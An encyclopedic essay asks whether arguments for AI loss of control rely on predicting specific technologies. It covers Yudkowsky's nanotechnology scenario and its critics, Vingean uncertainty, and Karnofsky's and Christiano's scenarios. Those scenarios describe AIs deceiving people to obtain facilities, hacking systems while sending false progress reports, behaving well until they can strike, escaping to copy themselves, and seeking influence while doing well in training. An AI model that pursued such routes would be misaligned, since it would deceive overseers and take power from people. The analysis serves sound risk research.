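# Whether loss of human control to AI requires confident predictions about specific future technologies

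## The claim and what it assumes

Loss of control to artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry in the early decades of computing. The modern version usually concerns AI far more capable than any human. People who expect such a system to overpower humanity cannot say exactly how it would do so, because it might use inventions that nobody has yet made. Some writers think this gap does not weaken the argument, while others think the argument relies on unstated guesses about what technology can do.

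The best-known case is a dispute about nanotechnology. It centres on a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, described in *AGI ruin* (2022). In it, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that use sunlight to multiply in the open air. The machines enter human bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. They would be products of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things by placing atoms or molecules exactly.

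In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed the laboratory record and guessed that, at the pace of research at the time, such nanobots were at least sixty years away, if they were possible in practice at all. titotal did not conclude that the danger from AI goes away without them, but *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* opens with that view, stating that Yudkowsky's picture of AI as a threat to human existence "largely hinges on" this one technology. The same essay then outlines a scenario without nanobots, in which an AI takes over a country, builds robots and releases biological weapons.

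In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect a superintelligence to work out some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. But they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument". They think humanity would lose even if no such technology could exist, and they deliberately left it out of the book's takeover story. Yudkowsky had already offered the 2022 story as a "concrete example" of the more general claim that a mind with enough cognitive power, and a reasonable channel for influencing the world, would not find it hard to acquire overwhelming capabilities of its own. The two sides could therefore agree about all of the chemistry and still disagree about whether it matters to the argument.

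### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a looser final condition, "no clear path to regaining control". This is easier to apply because people in the middle of such an event might not know whether they could regain control.

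Usage varies widely beyond these two documents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, policy documents and academic papers and found no common meaning. Some definitions apply only to AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine". Some imply that the loss is permanent, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. Stix and colleagues propose a scale from small deviations, through damage that people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control. They reserve the last term for permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

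That last label conflates loss of control with extinction, though either could happen without the other. People might live on for centuries, even comfortably, under AI systems whose decisions nobody could overrule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote that the results of permanent loss of control would vary in severity, and that extinction is only one of them. Conversely, a group could end humanity with a plague designed by an AI that did exactly what its users asked.

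Takeover is a narrower term than loss of control and refers to cases where AI systems deliberately seize power. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that advanced AI would have the means to do this. He specified that he meant a literal defeat, not that AI would "subtly manipulate us" or leave people less informed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own decisions no longer matter. Other researchers call a broad version of the passive kind gradual disempowerment, which happens through the economy, government and culture and doesn't require any AI to seize power.

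Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so on their account enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. If a city's food deliveries collapse because several automated systems interfere with one another, the city has lost control of something that matters, even though nothing has taken over. The dispute about nanotechnology is about takeover, because only the takeover argument has to explain how an AI would get its power.

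### The argument in four premises

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a standard statement of the case for disaster, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people's actual reasons are a "probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and that a tidy deduction is useful mainly for organising discussion. With that caution, the takeover argument comes to this:

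1. Developers build far-superhuman AI.
2. The AI is misaligned.
3. The AI can turn its cognitive ability into power.
4. People cannot stop it in time.

If all four premises are true, people lose control. None of the premises has to be certain. The probability that all four are true is the probability of premise 1, multiplied by the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on, so doubt about any premise lowers it.

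In premise 1, far-superhuman AI means AI that greatly exceeds both the best humans and humanity's combined effort at nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, suggests starting the analysis from something much weaker, a billion AIs that each at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anyone who thinks that developers will never build far-superhuman AI can reject the argument at premise 1 without discussing nanotechnology.

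In premise 2, an AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. This can happen by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A chatbot that flatters its users is also misaligned, but it doesn't threaten human control. The takeover argument also requires that the AI's goals give it a reason to resist correction, and that it tends to act on that reason.

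The dispute over nanotechnology concerns premise 3. Power here means being able to get one's way against opposition, and it usually depends on money, computing hardware, weapons, factories and people willing to help. An AI starts with thoughts and some channel to the outside, perhaps an internet connection, and has to acquire these resources from there. Yudkowsky's story is one proposed way to do so, but titotal objects that a crucial step may not be feasible: if nobody can build the nanomachines, or if building them takes decades of experiments, then brilliant designs for them confer no power. Epoch AI similarly complains that forecasters in general have thought hard about how good AIs might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

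The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: acting autonomously, deceiving, modelling other minds, knowing its own situation, evading oversight, persuading, and copying itself. An AI system might do each of these with information and a network connection, and none is a future invention. According to the report, the list is incomplete, and experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, at what level, would be enough for loss of control.

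Premise 4 mixes two questions. The first is about whether people would notice, whether those who noticed would agree on what to do, and whether they had already given the AI access to things they could not easily take back. People can discuss that without a theory of future technology. The second is how much time people would have, which does depend on the technology. titotal argues that an AI that needed human laboratory workers would have to move at human speed, and that one that tried to replace them would first need a specialised automated laboratory, itself a large project. Either way, people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attempt if they looked for it. They would not have that chance against an AI that could do everything it needed over a weekend on computers it already had.

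In a December 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, Kraus similarly separates how hard it is to align an AI from whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and treats both as open questions. A reader can therefore accept the most pessimistic view of alignment and still want to know how the overthrow is supposed to work.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the literature discusses premises 3 and 4 together under the term "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could be an AI, a government or a company.

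*Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may also have to be safe from counterattack. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so the argument for catastrophe does not strictly need one.

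Bostrom treated having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, combines them by requiring that an actor have both the ability and the plausible will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. Pimpale finds a near-precedent in the late 1940s, when the United States had atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers wanted to strike while the monopoly lasted, but their government never did.

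Pimpale also notes that the concept itself assumes no particular mechanism, but the size of the lead an actor needs does depend on the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first AI to achieve self-replicating nanotechnology could destroy every competitor with a lead of "mere months". With slower means, the same lead might not be nearly enough. Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if AI takes months or years to become strongly superhuman, because several projects would be advancing at once and none would be far ahead.

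### What "requires" could mean

Whether the argument that humans could lose control to AI requires predictions about specific technologies depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

A traveller with a connecting flight can reasonably say that she might miss it without knowing whether the cause would be fog, a queue at passport control or a distant gate. It is enough that delays long enough to make her miss it happen, and that nothing makes them irrelevant, such as the same aircraft continuing to her destination with her on board. Calling an AI takeover plausible similarly requires only a reason to think that a highly capable AI would tend to find some means of taking control, and no known barrier that would block every means. A barrier to one of them, such as the failure of nanotechnology, leaves the others open.

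Suppose instead that she wants to know whether she will *probably* miss the flight. She now needs numbers. She can work through the causes, asking how late the first plane usually lands and how long the walk takes, or she can find out how many passengers miss this connection in an ordinary month, in which case she again doesn't need to know the causes. No such record exists for far-superhuman AI, so a person who calls takeover likely must rely on either general reasoning about what intelligence can do or estimates of particular routes. The two sides disagree about whether the general reasoning is enough to support that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares make this stronger kind of claim when they write that humanity's defeat is the "most likely outcome" of building a superintelligence. Many of the experts whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes make a weaker claim, that loss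 of control is likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be.

Preparations differ in how much they assume about what will go wrong. The traveller can put her medicine and a toothbrush in her hand luggage without settling on a cause or a probability, because they will be useful whatever strands her. A seat near the aircraft door is a narrower precaution, since it saves a few minutes if the gate is far away but does nothing about fog. Preparations against loss of control differ in the same way. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people deploy AI systems, what resources those systems can reach and what actions they are permitted to take. They chose these measures because the measures do not depend on settling which capabilities would be dangerous. A rule that DNA companies must screen their orders, on the other hand, would obstruct the AI in Yudkowsky's story but do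 little to stop one that worked by breaking into banks.

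## The view that the result can be predicted without the means

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a kind of prediction that people make every day. Yudkowsky described it in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives her to the airport. The visitor doesn't know which way the friend will turn at the next junction, let alone the whole route, but she is confident that the car will reach the airport. She would be just as confident if the friend lived across the city and had to take different roads.

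Most predictions work through the steps between the present and the result. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be in ten years, for example, starts from where the planets are now and calculates forward. The visitor skips the intermediate steps. According to Yudkowsky, she needs to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city well enough to drive across it, but she does not need to know the city herself.

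On this view, people facing a misaligned, far-superhuman AI cannot predict the steps it would take, which might include inventions that nobody has thought of, but they can predict the outcome.

### Why uncertainty about each move does not add up

Whether doubt about each step builds up into doubt about the result depends on how the traveller chooses the steps. Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with a left and a right branch, and only one sequence of turns leads out. One walker tosses a coin at every junction, and another is a guide who knows the maze. An observer without a map gives each branch a probability of one half for both walkers. Yet she expects the guide to get out every time and gives the coin-tosser one chance in 2^10, or 1,024, because she knows that the guide's turns will fit the layout, whatever it is, while the coin-tosser's turns are unrelated to it.

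The observer watching the guide is in a state called Vingean uncertainty. She is unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will reach. The term comes from *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. It refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. The editor who rejected the story told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

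Arbital's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not do this, but they knew it would try to win and was good at it. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could, in theory, work through all of the program's calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take impossibly long, and the person would be running the program by hand rather than predicting what it will do.

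Arbital then contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still give each legal move a probability, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position she expects the same moves from both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to do far better over the whole game. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that she has missed something and is in more trouble than she realised, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it drew a bad move by chance and that she will win sooner.

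This is puzzling at first, because the rules of chess are fully known and the result follows exactly from the moves. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing the rules is different from knowing all their consequences, which no player can fully work out. A stronger player knows more of these consequences than a weaker one, so a strong player's unexpected move is evidence about the game itself.

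The supplement uses a current chess program, Stockfish 17, in place of Deep Blue. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could not predict its moves in a match against them, but could easily predict that it would win. They argue that the same applies to AI systems that act in the real world. The smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve whatever they are aiming for.

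### What a chess rating takes for granted

*Belief in Intelligence* also considers whether such a belief might be empty. A weak player who tries to guess the next move of Kasparov, or of some lesser grandmaster, will guess the same move for both. Yudkowsky answers that if she believes Kasparov is better, she expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for him. Her belief doesn't specify which position, but a series of defeats for Kasparov would refute it.

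Chess players express this kind of belief as a number, the Elo rating. The formula for predicting a result from two ratings is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each have an expected score of one half. Every 400 points added to the gap multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. With a gap of 1,000 points, the exponent is −2.5, and 10^(−2.5) is about 0.0032, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.0032, or about 99.7%. Over a thousand games, the weaker player would score about three points, perhaps from six draws.

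*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* lists Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the highest human rating ever as 2882. The 818-point gap implies an expected score of about 99.1% for Stockfish, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. These odds are theoretical, since chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics, so it is a very clear example of predicting a result without the means. But it depends on both players having a known goal, fixed rules and equal starting forces. None of these conditions clearly holds for a conflict between AI and humanity.

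The missing goal looks like the most serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also argue that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would want. Without knowing an agent's goal, nobody can predict the result by assuming the agent will succeed. Their side answers with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine containing superconducting cables. Someone who found the cables could infer that the machine was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an AI with almost any ambitious goal would benefit from having more resources and from nobody being able to switch it off. The prediction is then that people would lose control under most of the goals the AI might have. This reasoning supports the premise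 that the AI is misaligned and resists correction, which the takeover argument assumes from the start.

The absence of fixed rules may help the AI. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is too small for greater intelligence to help. But a program that found a way onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. An agent in the wider world may also have options that others would not recognise even if they saw them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water over the walls, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes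 it work.

Open rules also help the weaker side, though. The rules of chess don't let a player who is losing to Stockfish unplug it, but people in conflict with an AI could shut down data centres, refuse to deliver parts or go back to working on paper, provided they noticed the conflict in time.

The condition of equal forces fails most obviously. A program that wins from the normal starting position may lose to an amateur if it begins without its queen, and an AI would begin without factories, soldiers or a body. Being outnumbered by opposing players, however, is no disadvantage in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters playing together against AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained in less than 24 hours in 2017, with a day to confer over each move. The essay's author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero.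 The same passage nevertheless uses chess to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

### Hard calls and easy calls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens by dividing predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of its examples. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without calculating where each molecule will go. The book argues that good forecasting consists largely of finding questions that are easy in this way.

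They apply the distinction directly to takeover. They write that it is "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard one how it would do so. Their best guess is that it would use strange technology that people did not know was possible, as when the Aztecs faced guns. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another of the book's online supplements, makes a similar division. It says that the exact technology a superintelligence would reach is difficult to predict, but that it is easier to predict that the superintelligence would operate close to the limits of physics.

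The ice cube and the chess program are easy to predict for different reasons. Almost every possible lottery draw makes a given ticket lose, and almost every arrangement of the molecules in the glass is one in which the ice has melted, so a forecaster only has to count the possibilities. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of claim an "antiprediction", meaning one that sounds daring but covers nearly all the possibilities. His example is that aliens, if people ever meet them, will not have a sense of humour. This seems like a specific claim only because all the minds that people know happen to have one.

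Stockfish wins because it selects moves that lead to a win, so a forecaster has to know something about its ability to select them. If it moved at random, it would lose to any competent player, because most sequences of legal moves don't lead to its victory. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point when others suggested that gas spreading through a room is also heading for a goal. The commenter wrote that to be 99.9999% sure of a result that includes 99.9999% of all possible states is to know nothing.

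Predicting that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is more like predicting who will win a chess game than predicting that an ice cube will melt. Most ways events could unfold do not put an AI in charge of the world, so the AI would have to steer events toward that outcome against resistance. Counting possible outcomes is more useful for another prediction the book treats as easy, that a superintelligence would rearrange the Earth in a way that left no survivors. Relatively few arrangements of a planet keep people alive, so if an AI had the power to rearrange it and no concern for people, their survival would be luck. But this prediction assumes that the AI has already defeated humanity.

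Quirk agrees that superintelligence could defeat humanity, but objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. An example near the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's own book is a reason to doubt such certainty. Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, was on an airliner that broke up in the air in 1972. Her death would have been easy to predict, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a source of hope.

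### "Some technology" and "this technology"

The claim that some technology would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage is logically weaker than the claim that nanotechnology would, because a different technology could provide that advantage. A proof that nobody could build nanomachines would therefore refute the general claim only if nanotechnology were the only candidate.

People can be sure that something exists without being able to identify it. In a room of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates, and we can know this without asking anyone for theirs. The claim that some decisive technology exists also needs a general argument if there is no example to support it, although that argument is unlikely to be as strong as the one about birthdays.

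Earlier writers had described a single AI seizing control through nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo noted that such scenarios are difficult to describe in detail because the relevant technologies do not exist yet. He still thought it very likely that some future technologies would give an actor a decisive strategic advantage if no one else had them. He therefore thought the plausibility of these scenarios depended mainly on whether AI would develop fast enough for one actor to get that far ahead.

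People who do not expect AI to escape human control often accept a similar claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The "dominance" group expects the first country or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others, perhaps through huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, or defences that make nuclear deterrence useless. It differs from the "extinction" group mainly in expecting the people who build the AI to stay in charge of it. The "replacement" group expects AI to take over much of people's work, but not to produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over everyone else. Its members reject the general claim, so an argument about nanotechnology alone would not settle their disagreement with the other two groups.

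Yudkowsky and Soares defend the general claim by pointing to engineering, where a project can succeed even if a thousand designs fail, as long as one works. The many seventeenth-century aircraft designs that could not fly showed only that a working one was hard to find. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on nanotechnology therefore argues that when a task is concrete, any method will do, and physics is known to permit it, history suggests that there is often some way to succeed.

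This is good evidence that people underestimate future technology, but weaker evidence that an AI could win a conflict with them. The Wright brothers had no opponent adapting to stop them, whereas people who discovered that an AI was trying to take control would change what they were doing. Their response may defeat a plan that would otherwise have worked, unless the AI finishes before they understand what is happening.

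Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Ngo. They do not regard nanotechnology as critical to their argument, and they think humanity would lose even if no single invention were decisive.

### Examples as lower bounds

Yudkowsky's argument is meant not to depend on any particular technology, but he has described nanotechnology in detail. *AGI ruin* presents it as a lower bound, or minimum, on what a superintelligence could do. If nanotechnology is possible and would be enough to defeat humanity, then a superintelligence could do at least that much, and it would choose another method only if that served its goals better.

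A chess spectator might reason in the same way. She sees a forced checkmate in five moves for Stockfish and concludes that Stockfish will win. She does not predict that it will play those moves, since it may have found a checkmate in three. Her line shows that a win is available only if she has not overlooked a defence, although Stockfish may still win in some other way if she has. A lower bound similarly depends on the example being feasible, so titotal's doubts about nanobots matter to anyone relying on that example.

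The nanotechnology supplement draws lower bounds from things that already exist and from calculations. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves, and their numbers can double in less than a day, so such machines are physically possible. In 1998, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, essentially a tiny pressure tank made of diamond or corundum, and calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A person who had them could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this exact design might not work, but they deny that this is a reason to think nothing could ever carry oxygen hundreds of times better than blood does.

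The calculations are deliberately cautious in some respects. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), the main technical work on molecular nanotechnology, describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. Drexler chose rods because they were easier to analyse than electronics, not because he thought they were the best possible design. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a different design and estimated, less cautiously, that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. But a cautious estimate of a machine's performance doesn't show that anyone could build it. If Drexler's machines were impossible to build, the lower bound would drop to what biology has already achieved. That is still impressive, but someone would have to argue separately that it was enough to defeat humanity.

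Another problem is that these bounds describe what physics allows, while the takeover argument concerns what an AI could achieve from its starting position. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the physical possibility of nanotechnology does not guarantee that early superhuman AIs could build it. Their best guess is that these AIs could, because in their view the problem is mostly one of thinking, and they do not expect the testing to take very long.

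### From skill to success

The argument infers that an AI can reach a particular goal from its current situation because it is better than people at reaching goals. The airport example shows that this inference also requires a route to the goal to exist. If the only bridge to the airport has collapsed, the best driver in the city will do no better than the worst. The visitor doesn't need to know which road the driver will take, but her confidence depends on one being open, which she hardly thinks about because cities nearly always have an open road.

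A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared the driver to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on whenever the room gets too cold. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows where such predictions fail. A thermostat connected to a small heater will keep the room at 20°C on a mild night but not in a hard frost, and a cleverer thermostat would not help. Predicting the temperature on the coldest night of the year therefore requires knowing something about the heater.

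The commenter added that people can predict Kasparov will beat an ordinary master because his record shows that he can. Elo ratings work for the same reason, since they summarise games already played. Far-superhuman AI has no such record, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that a way to take control exists and that the AI would find it before people could block it.

Proponents of this view argue that the world offers far more options than any game, that present technology is far from its physical limits, and that groups with much better technology have usually defeated groups with worse. These are general claims about technology. Someone can believe that much powerful technology remains undiscovered, and that discovering it mainly takes thinking, without predicting any particular invention. Someone who believes instead that discovery depends mostly on slow experiments and large factories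 will doubt that an AI could easily develop such technology, however intelligent it is.

Defining intelligence as success would avoid this question. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of doing so, because it describes intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. If a superintelligence is by definition superb at steering the world, then it gets its way. But then, to know that an AI was superintelligent, people would have to show both that it outperformed every scientist and strategist and that its abilities were enough to steer a world full of people who object. Supporters can define far-superhuman AI in terms of cognitive work without weakening their argument, as long as they then give reasons for thinking that such work leads to power.

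The Stockfish comparison also doesn't cover everything the book claims. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" to defeat humanity. Such an AI would not outmatch its cleverest human opponents the way Stockfish outmatches a grandmaster. Its advantages would be that it could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, and that the copies would all work towards the same goal, think faster than people and never rest. Whether those advantages are enough depends on what a very large number of tireless experts could do with existing tools.

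## The view that existing technology is enough

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could defeat humans by inventing new technology may still worry about a very large number of AIs that are each about as capable as a skilled person. These AIs would have the tools that people already have, including computers, bank accounts, factories and weapons. An argument based on this scenario depends on a forecast about AI itself, but not on a forecast about what the AI would invent.

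In some versions of this argument the AIs band together and overpower people, while in others people lose control without being attacked, because they hand over the work that used to give them influence.

### Three hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky made the best-known argument that an attack of this kind is possible in 2022, on his blog Cold Takes. He summarises Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence that can out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone, but sets it aside because he thinks the danger does not depend on it. He instead imagines an AI that has no body and is no cleverer than people, but can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do working remotely from a computer. He asks readers to suppose that such AIs, for some strange reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason for later essays because he first wants to know whether they could succeed.

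The danger in this picture comes from the number of AI systems. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained the first human-level AI has access to enough computers to run a great many copies of it.

Karnofsky estimated how many by adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would then need 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

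10^30 operations / 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to a little over 300 million years, enough for the developer to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparisons, that is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and over 100 times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves. It is also about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

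Karnofsky regards this as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and look for ways to fit more copies onto the computers they had. Many of them might have the skills of highly paid scientists, programmers or financial traders. He thinks they could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

### How the compute figures have aged

Karnofsky chose his figures for a world in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, which he considered fairly soon. He assumed that training the AI would take about ten times as much computing as Cotra's report expected to be available by then, and that running it would take about a tenth of the report's central estimate.

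Developers have since built AI systems that can carry out long programming and research tasks on their own, with training runs still far smaller than 10^30 operations. This makes the danger seem closer and the initial population of AI copies seem smaller. Suppose that human-level AI takes only 10^27 operations to train and that each copy still needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run about 300,000 copies for a year. That is the size of a very large company's workforce, and nobody would expect it to overpower the world by numbers alone.

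The computing used for training is also a poorer guide than it was in 2022, because AI companies now have vast data centres to serve their customers. Counting chips is more direct. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so in theory it could run ten of Karnofsky's remote workers. Ten million such chips could run 100 million workers. The real number would be lower, since chips seldom work at their peak and many recent models use a lot of extra computing to reason before they answer.

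Speed can also make up for numbers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. On a simple count, the copies would do the work of a million people. The paper also predicts that a country's power will come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, because chips will in effect let it turn money into workers.

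Karnofsky's conclusion can hold even if the first generation of AIs is much smaller, since it requires only that AIs eventually rival people in numbers and resources. But a smaller first generation makes the argument depend more on later growth. That growth needs chips, which people make and sell, so it would probably take longer and give people more chances to notice something wrong.

### From numbers to power

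To make the threat feel real, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act only through the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and about AIs without bodies for the same reason. However, people can unplug the computers that AIs run on, whereas nobody on Earth could cut off the other planet's electricity.

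Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and he discusses in an appendix how they might deal with it. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run computers and build equipment without interference. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent it for them, so that it looked like an ordinary business. They might also exploit security flaws to use a company's computers for their own purposes, while the company saw only reports that its projects were going well. If AIs were already operating a country's drones and other military equipment, they might be able to defend some territory openly or strike a deal with a government.

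The headquarters could then earn money, buy more computers and recruit more people. Karnofsky suggests that governments might notice it gathering resources and behaving badly, yet hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs could then win by building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, by breaking into enough computer systems to disable everyone else's, or by developing powerful new weapons. Such weapons would be new technology, but he offers them as one option among several.

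Restricting the number of AIs might not prevent this. If governments allowed only a few human-level AIs, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, earn money through human partners and rent computers to run more copies.

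A common objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single group of AIs could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs shared goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate with one another. The relevant comparison would then be between all the AIs and all the humans.

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on that condition. Three hundred million soldiers are much less dangerous if they belong to fifty rival armies than if they belong to one. Copies of the same AI might well cooperate, but AIs from competing developers might have different goals, and some might be loyal to the people they work for. In that case people would have defenders as numerous and skilled as the attackers. Karnofsky uses large numbers to show what a united population of AIs could do, but he also needs to show that they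 would unite.

He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He points out that people in revolutions and civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. The AIs in his main scenario behave well nearly all the time while they wait for such a chance. Companies and governments keep creating more of these AIs and giving them more to run because they are useful.

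### Losing control without a fight

In Karnofsky's story, people give the AIs much of their power for ordinary commercial reasons. Other writers keep this part of the story but leave out the conspiracy.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error doesn't work in the same way for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no quick test of whether he has decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to make people much better at the first kind of task than the second.

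A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. Preventing crime would achieve this, but so would hiding the force's failures and discouraging complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become so complicated that people needed other AI systems to correct them, and those would also pursue easily measured goals. Investors would still legally own companies, but advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having the effects they wanted.

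Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

Christiano also tells a second story, in which some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would have good reason to do well in training to gain influence, so training might fail to weed it out. These systems would be helpful until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack made many automated systems fail together, and people could not recover. Control could also be lost quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and found it ignored, and their attempts to respond failed for the same reason. This would be a kind of takeover, although it needs neither a single mastermind nor a new weapon.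 Christiano puts little weight on the details, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". He bases his concern on the general tendency for influence-seeking systems to appear and spread.

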